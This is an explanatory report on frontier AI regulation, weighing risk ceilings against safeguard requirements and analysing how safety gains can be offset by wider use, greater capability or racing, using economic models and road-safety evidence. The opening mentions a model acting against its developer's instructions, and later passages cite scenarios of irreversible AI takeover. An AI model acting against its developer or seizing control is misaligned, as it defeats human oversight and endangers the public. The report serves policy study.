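# Risk ceilings and safeguard requirements for frontier AI

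## What are a risk ceiling and a safeguard requirement?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A single model can write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. These abilities could also help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a capable enough model might act against its developer's instructions. Regulators can limit these dangers with a risk ceiling or a safeguard requirement. A risk ceiling is a fixed upper limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an activity may pose, whatever safeguards the developer uses. A safeguard requirement obliges the developer to have a named protective measure, or a measure of a stated strength, in place, but sets no limit on the risk that remains.

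Suppose a company wants to release a new model that can give an amateur enough help with biology to make a dangerous pathogen, and two regulators have to approve the release. One enforces a risk ceiling, under which the chance that the model contributes to an event killing a thousand people or more must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The company has to estimate that chance and defend its estimate. The other regulator requires specific safeguards. Filters must screen users' questions and the model's answers for weapons-related biology. The company must use security of a specified grade to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Outside experts must have spent a set number of weeks trying to get past the filters.

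Suppose that the yearly chance of such an event would be 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, and that the filters and security together remove 95% of that risk. The chance is then 1 in 20,000, and both regulators approve. A year later, the model has ten times as many users and the same safeguards. If risk grows in proportion to use, the chance is now 1 in 2,000, which is five times the ceiling, but the model still passes the checklist. The regulators could also disagree in the other direction. If the company had given an unfiltered model only to two hundred vetted vaccine researchers, the risk might have been far below the ceiling, but the model would have failed the first item on the checklist.

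The model's scale changed during that year. Scale is the amount of risky activity, measured by the number of users, tasks or copies of a model. Growth in scale matters most to the choice between the two rules when the safeguards prompt it. Offsetting means responding to a safety gain by doing more of the risky activity, so that total risk falls less than expected, or rises. The company was offsetting if it widened its release because the filters worked so well. If it would have won those users anyway, the growth was ordinary, and the harm the filters prevented should be counted in full.

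### Risk and what remains of it

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to international safety standards. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths then equals the certainty of one death, and few people would treat those alike. A risk ceiling can avoid this problem by limiting the chance of reaching a given level of severity, with a different limit for each level if needed. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, describes such limits as an "X% chance of Y harm". In its illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% chances of the same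 harms might not be.

A risk ceiling needs both a severity and a maximum acceptable probability. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it does about them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. This definition doesn't specify how probable such an incident may be before OpenAI holds a model back.

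Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are working. In the imagined release, the risk before safeguards, which engineers call inherent risk, is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the residual risk is 1 in 20,000. To decide whether to accept a residual risk, an organisation needs risk acceptance criteria, which are the conditions under which it judges a risk acceptable. In British nuclear regulation, Ziosi and colleagues report, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The upper figure is a ceiling. Between the two figures, the operator must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, so its duty depends on what further reduction would cost. Other criteria contain no number. For example, under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the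 art.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The word "threshold" causes much of the confusion in this field. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened at the AI Action Summit, warns that there are no universally accepted definitions. Some people count the required safeguards as part of a capability threshold, and others treat them as a response to crossing it. Three kinds of threshold nonetheless recur, and they measure different things. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, sets them out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

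A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two legal examples. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Compute is a convenient measure because developers can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But better algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computation, and some very large models have only harmless abilities. The Frontier Model Forum therefore regards compute as, at best, a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

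A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is the point at which a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create a known threat. Evaluators can test for something like this directly. For example, they could give the same task to two groups of people with some training in biology, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and the model, and compare the results. Running such a test is much easier than estimating how many people will die.

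A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A risk ceiling is a fixed risk threshold that no list of safeguards can override. The three kinds of threshold can be used together, and most participants in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted several, each with its own metric and purpose. For instance, one kind might identify a system for scrutiny, and another might determine whether the developer can deploy it.

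A capability threshold that triggers safeguards is not a risk ceiling. In the imagined release, the model crosses the threshold for biology, the company installs the filters, and the threshold has no further effect, whether the residual risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. The threshold also applies equally to a release to two hundred researchers and a release to the whole public, because the model's underlying ability is the same in both. The risk differs because of who uses the model, how many they are and how well the rest of society can defend itself. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that capability is a proxy for risk, and that developers who rely on it often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. They point to work that ties capability thresholds to quantitative risk tiers and modelled scenarios, which would bring capability thresholds closer to risk ceilings.

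Companies have blurred the distinction between capability thresholds and risk thresholds by calling the first the second. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models by "risk level" from Low to Critical, and the company committed to deploying only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. This rule limited what a safeguarded model could do in tests, although it looked like a ceiling on residual risk. In cybersecurity, for example, Medium meant that a model made skilled attackers more efficient at key tasks, such as by saving them more than half their time. The levels included no figure for the likelihood of harm. The "critical risk threshold" in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that could end in catastrophe. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, it depends on whether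 the model would "substantially contribute" to one. Both thresholds are defined by the model's part in an attack, without the probability that an attack takes place.

OpenAI's newer framework comes closer to setting a risk ceiling. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of several harms and will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". However, the framework's "risk tiers" still describe abilities, and OpenAI does not specify an acceptable probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found that none stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

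### Numbers, rates and baselines

A risk ceiling limits the harm itself, while a safeguard requirement specifies the means of preventing it. A safeguard requirement can still contain a number. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a rule that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, must succeed less than 1% of the time. This limits the filter's failure rate, so the developer could comply even if nearly ten of a thousand serious attempts got through, or nearly ten thousand of a million. A strict rule can also be a safeguard requirement. If a regulator forbids release until certain protections work, the ban ends once they do, however much risk remains.

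Even a true limit on harm may cap a rate and leave the total free. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines double their flying hours, the expected number of such failures doubles, and every aircraft still meets the standard. The same arithmetic applies to a model. If each query carries a small probability *p* of leading to a catastrophe, and users send *N* queries a year, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is

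1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ *pN*, as long as *pN* is small.

If each query carries a 1 in 100 trillion risk, five billion queries would give the imagined model its total risk of 1 in 20,000, and fifty billion would give 1 in 2,000. The formula is a simplification because it treats queries as independent and equally dangerous. A few skilled, malicious users probably account for most of the danger, and someone who has stolen the weights can use the model without sending the company any queries.

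A limit per model is also a kind of rate, because the total risk it allows depends on how many models there are. If five developers each released one model with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and the risks were independent, the public would face a total yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion concerns each company's own procedures.

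The remaining source of confusion is the baseline against which risk is measured. Absolute risk is the whole chance of harm from an activity. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world in which rival models are already available. Developers rely heavily on marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists "heightened marginal risk" as one feature of the risks that most warrant a safety framework, meaning that the model is more than a similarly effective substitute for existing tools. This makes sense, because if anyone can already download a model that gives the same help with pathogens, holding back another one prevents little harm.

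The baseline for measuring marginal risk can move. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect in which absolute risk rises unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 10% relative to the previous model, and everyone accepts that increase as small. After ten releases, the chance is 2.6 times what it was, even though every release stayed within the accepted limit. A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI, for example, measures help to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021, so newer models don't change the baseline. But this still measures only added ability. A limit on marginal risk caps total risk only if the baseline stays fixed and someone adds up the increments.

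### What each approach offers

A ceiling is attractive because it addresses the harm itself. People want to avoid the thousand deaths, and they care about filters only so far as filters prevent them. A ceiling also lets the developer choose how to meet it, and the developer may know cheaper methods than the regulator does. The imagined company could improve its filters, limit the number of users, or train a model that knows less biology, and it could switch between these as techniques improve without waiting for anyone to rewrite a checklist.

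In exchange, the regulator has to judge an estimate. A developer might present the estimate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some researchers want safety cases to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a set level for as long as the model is in use. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but considers them hard to apply now because frontier AI has little accident history and may fail in unprecedented ways. Some participants at the AI Action Summit disputed this reasoning, arguing that nuclear power was also a young industry when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

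A regulator needs to know much less to enforce a safeguard requirement than a risk ceiling. An inspector can check whether a filter is running, who has access to the weights and what outside experts reported, without estimating the probability of a pandemic. The developer also knows in advance what to build. Inspection is harder if the rule specifies how strong a filter must be, because someone then has to attack the filter and count how often the attacks succeed, but this test is limited in scope and others can reproduce its result. But an inspector who finds all the required safeguards in place still does not know how much risk remains, or whether it has grown since the last visit.

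The choice between a risk ceiling and a safeguard requirement depends on whether a fixed ceiling is the only thing that stops developers from using safety gains to build more capable models or deploy them more widely. It also depends on whether anyone can estimate the risk from a frontier model well enough to enforce a ceiling.

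## When does a safeguard lead to more capability or wider use instead of less risk?

Total risk is roughly the risk per unit of activity times the scale of that activity, or *R* = *r* × *Q*, as in the earlier calculation for queries. We can use this formula to work out how large an offsetting change must be to cancel a safety gain.

A safeguard lowers *r*. Suppose that scale grows in response, and that each 1% fall in *r* brings a rise of about *e*% in *Q*. Economists call *e* an elasticity. If *e* is constant, *Q* is proportional to *r*⁻ᵉ, and total risk is proportional to *r*¹⁻ᵉ. For a safeguard that halves the risk per unit, the results are:

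| Elasticity *e* | Scale afterwards | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times as large | falls about 38% |
| 1 | twice as large | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as large | rises about 15% |

Offsetting cancels part of the safeguard's benefit when *e* is below 1, and the safeguard backfires when *e* is above 1. In the imagined release, the filters and security cut the risk per query by a factor of 20, and the number of users then grew tenfold. If the safeguards caused all of that growth, *e* was about 0.77. The yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 was still half what the model would have posed at its original scale without safeguards.

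The formula also covers capability if a query to a model that would be twice as dangerous without safeguards counts as two units. A developer that releases a more capable model because its filters have improved then raises *Q* even if it gains no users.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that if an AI system is certain to fail one day, and safeguards postpone the failure until the system is more powerful, then the safeguards make the first failure worse. They compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher, so the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones. This argument depends on failure being certain. An optimist can answer that safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt it, because safeguards rely on fallible people and because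 each further step towards perfect reliability is harder than the last. But imperfect safeguards can still make a likely failure unlikely, which lowers total risk unless capability and use grow enough to cancel the gain.

### How developers can spend a safety gain under a ceiling

A ceiling *C* requires that the risk per query, *r*, times the number of queries a year, *Q*, stay at or below *C*, so the developer may serve at most *C*/*r* queries a year. The ceiling binds if the developer would otherwise serve more. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 a year and each query carries a risk of 1 in 100 trillion. The developer may then serve ten billion queries a year, although it has demand for fifty billion. If a better filter halves the risk per query, the developer will serve twenty billion, the new limit. Use of the model doubles, and the total risk stays at 1 in 10,000 a year.

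The ceiling still keeps risk lower than it would otherwise be. Without it, the company would have served all fifty billion queries, and the better filter would have cut its total risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000.

If filters keep improving until the risk per query is a fifth of what it was, the company can serve all fifty billion queries within the limit, and the ceiling no longer restricts use. Further improvements then reduce total risk to the extent that demand doesn't grow in response, just as they would with no ceiling. A limit of 1 in 100 would have had no effect even before the filters improved.

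To turn a better safeguard into lower total risk, the regulator has to lower the ceiling. If *r* halves and the regulator cuts the ceiling by a quarter, the company can grow by half while total risk falls by a quarter. If the regulator cuts the ceiling by half, the entire gain goes to reducing risk, but the company gets no extra business from improving its filter and has less reason to try. Announcing a schedule of cuts in advance weakens this disincentive, because the company's own progress doesn't trigger the next cut. Regulators face the same problem with emission caps.

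Some supporters of risk ceilings want developers to use safety gains to build more capable models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a limit on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1% per month, as judged by third-party assessors. The group sees it as an advantage that companies with a strong safety case could build more capable models, since those models could help with safety research. In its illustrative example, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the scheme reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

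The total risk under a monthly limit depends on how long the danger lasts. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a ceiling of about 5% a month over a development period of up to 30 months. The ceiling alone guarantees only that the total chance of catastrophe stays below 77%. A developer that did its safety research first and then resumed development could meet the ceiling with a total risk of 8% or less. But when Gan varied the assumptions about how safety research works, the ceiling's effect ranged from cutting the total risk by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24. The ceiling can raise the risk because a developer that slows down spends more months operating a dangerous model.

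### Why would a developer respond to safety?

A developer offsets a safety gain by scaling up only if the risk affects its own interests. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people other than the developer's owners and staff. If the developer bears none of the harm, and no customer or rule makes its plans depend on safety, it has no reason to change its scale when *r* falls. Then *e* is zero, and the public keeps the whole safety gain.

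Liability is one such link. Suppose the company expects to pay for part of the harm it causes and passes all its costs on to customers. Then

*e* = (price elasticity of demand) × (share of expected harm payments in the cost of a query).

Suppose payments for harm make up 10% of the cost of a query, and a 1% price cut raises use by 2%. Each 1% cut in the risk per query, *r*, then raises use by about 0.2%, so *e* is 0.2. A safeguard that halves *r* lowers the price by 5% and raises use by about 11%, so total risk falls by about 45%. With the same demand, *e* exceeds 1 only if harm payments make up more than half the cost of a query. Liability also raises the price, which reduces use. A liable developer may therefore lose more of a safeguard's benefit to increased use than a developer that doesn't pay for harm, and still pose less risk. The link between risk and price is weak for the worst catastrophes,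 because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

Reputation affects how much customers use a model. They may avoid it after a serious incident or use it more once they trust it, but they respond to how safe it seems. A well-advertised filter that barely lowers *r* could therefore attract many new users and raise total risk, even though customers were responding sensibly to what they knew.

Rules can create the strongest link between safeguards and greater capability or wider use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes company policies that halt development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient. The halt ends once the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's policy worked this way in September 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). It required one tier of safeguards for a model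 able to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the next tier for a model able to dramatically accelerate AI development.

Such a rule builds in offsetting. Until the imagined company has working filters, it may not release its model, so there is no risk from release. Once the filters work, it may release the model to any number of people, and the yearly risk goes from zero to 1 in 20,000 and then to 1 in 2,000. This happens even if the company is indifferent to the harm, because the safeguard is what allows it to release the model. The elasticity formula doesn't apply because scale starts at zero, so the increase can't be expressed as a percentage.

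The rule may still be worth having, because without it a company might have released the unfiltered model at a risk of 1 in 1,000. The safeguard requirement therefore lowers risk compared with having no rule, even though inventing the safeguard raises risk compared with the day before it existed. People who disagree about whether a safeguard "reduced risk" are often making different comparisons.

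### Safety gains in a race

Competition gives developers a further reason to turn safety into speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and the team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it then avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *E*, where *E* is the enmity between teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is

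1 − *μ*/(*nE*), or zero if *μ* is at least *nE*.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. If two teams have maximum enmity and each knows its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a choice and don't model improvements in safety technology. Adding such improvements to the two-team example shows that some reduce the risk and others can increase it. Suppose research halves the speed that a team sacrifices for each unit of safety. Both teams then choose full safety, and the risk falls from 50% to zero. Now suppose instead that research makes carelessness less dangerous, so that the chance of disaster is *k*(1 − *s*), with *k* below 1. Each team then takes fewer precautions, because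 skimping on them adds less risk. As *k* falls from 1 to two-thirds, the chance of disaster is 1 − *k*/2, so it rises from 50% to 67%. At that point the teams have no precautions left to drop, and further reductions in *k* lower the risk, but it falls below 50% only when *k* is less than one half.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this second kind of improvement. In its model, two states compete for a military or political advantage from a new technology. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. Knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and the technology is perfectly safe at the third. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

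In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is a step behind the other. If the most powerful version of the AI carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If that chance is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. A safety improvement that lowers the chance from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%, under the example's other assumptions. Further improvements lower the overall chance, because the states are already behaving as recklessly as they can.

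Stafford and colleagues proved that this reversal can occur when neither state is ahead, provided that the weaker technology works moderately well and cautious deployment carries little risk. Their calculations showed the same reversal when one state was behind. It also occurred with more than two states, and when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it. It is more likely between mild rivals than bitter ones, who may already be deploying their most dangerous technology. The model concerns states that choose when to use a technology, so its percentages are weak evidence about companies, but companies can face the same choice between waiting and releasing early.

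Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that two kinds of safety progress can push companies in opposite directions. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed of 1, while a safety threshold advances at speed *g*. The firms risk a disaster only when the more advanced of them is above the threshold. They care about the risk because a disaster would end their own profits, even though they ignore the harm to everyone else. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard above the threshold is constant and the firms start level at the threshold, then:

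- pacing, in which both firms stay at the threshold and run no risk, can last only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*);
- a permanent race at full speed is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)*a*.

When *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 1.2, the firms can pace and a permanent race is not an equilibrium. If a safeguard cuts the hazard to 0.4, the firms can no longer sustain restraint and they race, so a disaster that pacing would have avoided becomes possible. But if safety research also speeds up, raising *g* to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing works again because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for safety research.

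In these models, safety technology backfires when danger is currently holding developers back. Developers that are already racing have less restraint to give up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models that case with three companies that put half their computing power into making models more capable. It uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the companies don't react, the chance falls to 63%. In equilibrium, they do react, raising capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. For larger gains in productivity, the companies' reaction cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. When the probabilities are converted to cumulative hazard, these results correspond to an *e* of roughly 0.25 to 0.35.

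Gan's figures describe an invented scenario and depend on assumptions about how much a head start is worth. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This supports the assumption that competition affects risk-taking, but it doesn't measure *e* for AI companies. Evidence from other safety measures is a better guide to the likely size of *e*.

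### Alternatives to a ceiling

A binding risk ceiling lets developers offset a safeguard with more capability or wider use, but only until total risk reaches a chosen limit. Alternatives to a ceiling may also keep total risk within that limit, depending on how they treat growth in scale.

A regulator could require safeguards to become stronger as use grows. If the imagined company's users increased tenfold, for example, its safeguards would have to remove 99.5% of the risk instead of 95%, which would keep total risk at 1 in 20,000. In the formula, this means *r* can be no more than *C*/*Q*, which is the same as requiring *r* × *Q* to be no more than *C*. A safeguard requirement that tightens in full proportion to scale is therefore a ceiling in another form. A requirement that tightens more slowly only partly prevents growth from offsetting the safeguards. If the permitted risk per query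 fell with the square root of scale, a tenfold increase in use would require safeguards that leave about a third as much risk per query, and total risk could still triple.

A practical advantage of this approach is that the regulator can accept the risk at the first release and require that growth not add to it, without knowing whether that risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 5,000. Someone still has to measure how much the safeguards have improved, and to track increases in capability as well as in the number of users. Anthropic's 2025 tiers became stricter as capability increased, but not as the number of users grew.

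A regulator could also limit scale directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses rules that cap how far a technology may scale in each period, with later caps depending on what has happened so far. While such a cap holds scale fixed, halving the risk per unit, *r*, halves total risk, whereas under a binding risk ceiling total risk would stay the same. But a cap on scale doesn't limit total risk directly, so if *r* turns out to be ten times higher than expected, total risk will be too.

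The other main alternative is a charge on risk, under which a developer pays in advance for the expected harm from its activities. This gives the developer a reason to improve its safeguards even when its risk is well below any limit. When *r* falls, the charge per query also falls, and the elasticity formula for liability applies. If the charge makes up 30% of the cost of a query and a 1% price cut raises use by 1%, halving *r* raises use by about 18% and cuts total risk by about 41%. Under a binding ceiling, the same safeguard would not reduce total risk.

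But a charge can't guarantee an upper limit on total risk. If the charge made up 80% of the cost, and a 1% price cut raised use by 2%, halving *r* would increase total risk by about 39%. An economist might accept that result if the charge were accurate, since customers would be paying for the extra expected harm. That reasoning is much weaker for a catastrophe that nobody can reverse or compensate for. The right charge also depends on the value of preventing such a catastrophe, which a regulator could easily set far too low.

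Gan's race model suggests how much a charge might reduce risk when developers compete. Each of the three companies normally counts only a third of the hazard that its own research creates. If a charge made each company count all of it, the chance of catastrophe might fall from 75% to 33%. A common rule that set the research share to best serve the companies' joint interests would reduce it to 6%. Even with the charge, companies can still gain by beating each other, so the race continues at a slower pace. A higher charge that reflected the losses of everyone outside the industry would slow it further. The regulator would need an estimate of the absolute risk to set that charge, just as it would to enforce a ceiling.

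## How much of a safety gain is spent in practice?

The best measurements of offsetting come from road traffic, where governments count deaths carefully and new safety rules start on known dates. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government required new cars in the mid to late 1960s to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, tougher windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether these rules had saved lives. He modeled death rates from before the rules using factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers, then projected the rates forward. The rules appeared to have made no difference to total deaths. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and crashes that damaged property had increased.

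Peltzman was most confident of his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In the elasticity model, this is full offsetting (*e* = 1). He was more cautious about the cause, and in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) he found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

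Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants, while Peltzman relied on trends in published totals. Projecting from such trends is fragile because it assumes that the old relationships would have continued, so any other factor that increased deaths in those years looks like an effect of the rules. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) instead used data on 236,000 individual vehicles. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile and were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The study estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives.

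A later study by Crandall and Graham reached a result between the two. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, the study covered American deaths from 1947 to 1981 and found some offsetting deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than would cancel the lives saved inside cars.

### Seat belts and anti-lock brakes

Seat-belt laws are a better test because American states adopted them in different years. Researchers look especially at deaths among people outside cars. A belt doesn't protect a pedestrian, so if more pedestrians die after drivers buckle up, careless driving is a likely reason.

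Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared belt use and deaths across all U.S. states from 1983 to 1997. Before they controlled for lasting differences between states, higher belt use went with more deaths among people outside cars, which is consistent with offsetting, but also with more deaths among car occupants. This is probably because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Once they controlled for those differences and isolated the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, a 1% rise in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 0.13%, and the effect on people outside cars was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

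That second estimate is too imprecise to rule out some offsetting. But about 35,000 car occupants died each year, compared with 5,000 people outside cars. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, the extra deaths outside cars would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved inside them.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. The government may have overstated how much belts help. Without a clear rise in deaths among people outside cars, the gap between the estimates is weak evidence that drivers became careless.

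*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and the main results again showed no effect on people outside cars. A few alternative calculations did show an effect. For example, when the researchers gave more weight to populous states, stricter enforcement was usually associated with more deaths outside cars. Some offsetting therefore remains possible, but full offsetting is very hard to reconcile with these results.

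Drivers offset more of the safety gain from anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking. In a trial in Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without them. Their paper, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, identifies six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

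*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) reports that the cabs with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall change. The additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the safety gain was fully offset in the number of crashes but only partly in harm. Riskier driving also doesn't show up everywhere. When NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, compared the speeds of passing cars, those with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

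### What makes offsetting larger or smaller

*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* compares the safety change that engineers expect with the one that occurs. For small changes, its measure of drivers' response is equivalent to *e* with the sign reversed. It places *e* for compulsory seat belts between about −0.2 and 0.1, where a negative number means that people drive more carefully. Other changes to cars and roads produced very different responses:

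| Change | What people did | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Protective beams inside car doors | Most drivers didn't know about them | Close to none |
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster, but kept a larger margin against skidding | Partial |
| Quicker acceleration | Drivers pulled out into gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, after a gain in safety margin of 0.50 seconds | About three-quarters |
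| Painted pedestrian crossings | Cars hit about twice as many people per pedestrian using the crossing | More than full |

The result for crossings may partly reflect where the authorities chose to paint them. But we would also expect it if paint made pedestrians feel much safer without making drivers more careful.

Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid describes a framework by James Hedlund that explains much of this variation. People compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, and they have a motive and the freedom to change their behaviour. Drivers notice better brakes each time they use them and can take advantage of them to arrive sooner, but they can't see a door beam. Several studies also found that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that reduce injuries in a crash.

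Recent research on masks, car safety systems and bicycle helmets also finds partial or mixed responses. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to study American mask orders. After an order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more, but the researchers couldn't tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but it described the compensation as "at best partial". A literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (2023) found mixed results for car safety systems. On bicycle helmets, the review cites a meta-analysis that found fewer injuries and little evidence of harmful side effects, as well as individual studies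 in which some helmeted cyclists rode faster.

### Do companies behave like drivers?

These studies measure individuals, most of whom risk their own lives. AI companies mostly put other people at risk, which weakens their reason to offset safety gains. But they have more scope to do so in other respects, because they test their safeguards and know when those safeguards improve. They can also increase their activity far more than a driver can, for example by serving ten times as many users. The small offsets for seat belts may partly reflect how little drivers had to gain from taking more risk, so AI companies' offsets could be larger.

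Professional racing is more like competition between companies. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, as especially strong evidence of large offsetting. A slightly faster racing driver is much more likely to win. In commercial aviation, however, flying recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money, so airlines have little reason to respond to further safety improvements by taking more risks. But early improvements in aircraft safety probably increased the number of crashes, because hardly anyone would fly if aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes.

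Trammell's model of an AI developer has the same pattern. Other people do an amount *S* of safety work, and the developer then chooses a capability level *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*). If the world survives, the developer receives a benefit of *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it places on a world without advanced AI. The developer's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*.

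Suppose *k* is 1. When *S* is also 1, the developer builds nothing and there is no risk. When *S* rises to 2, it builds a system with a 39% chance of catastrophe, and when *S* rises to 4, the chance is 53%. Safety work increases the risk over this range because it leads the developer to go ahead. But if the developer gains nothing from raising *C* above 3, it stops there, and increasing *S* to 8 reduces the risk to 31%.

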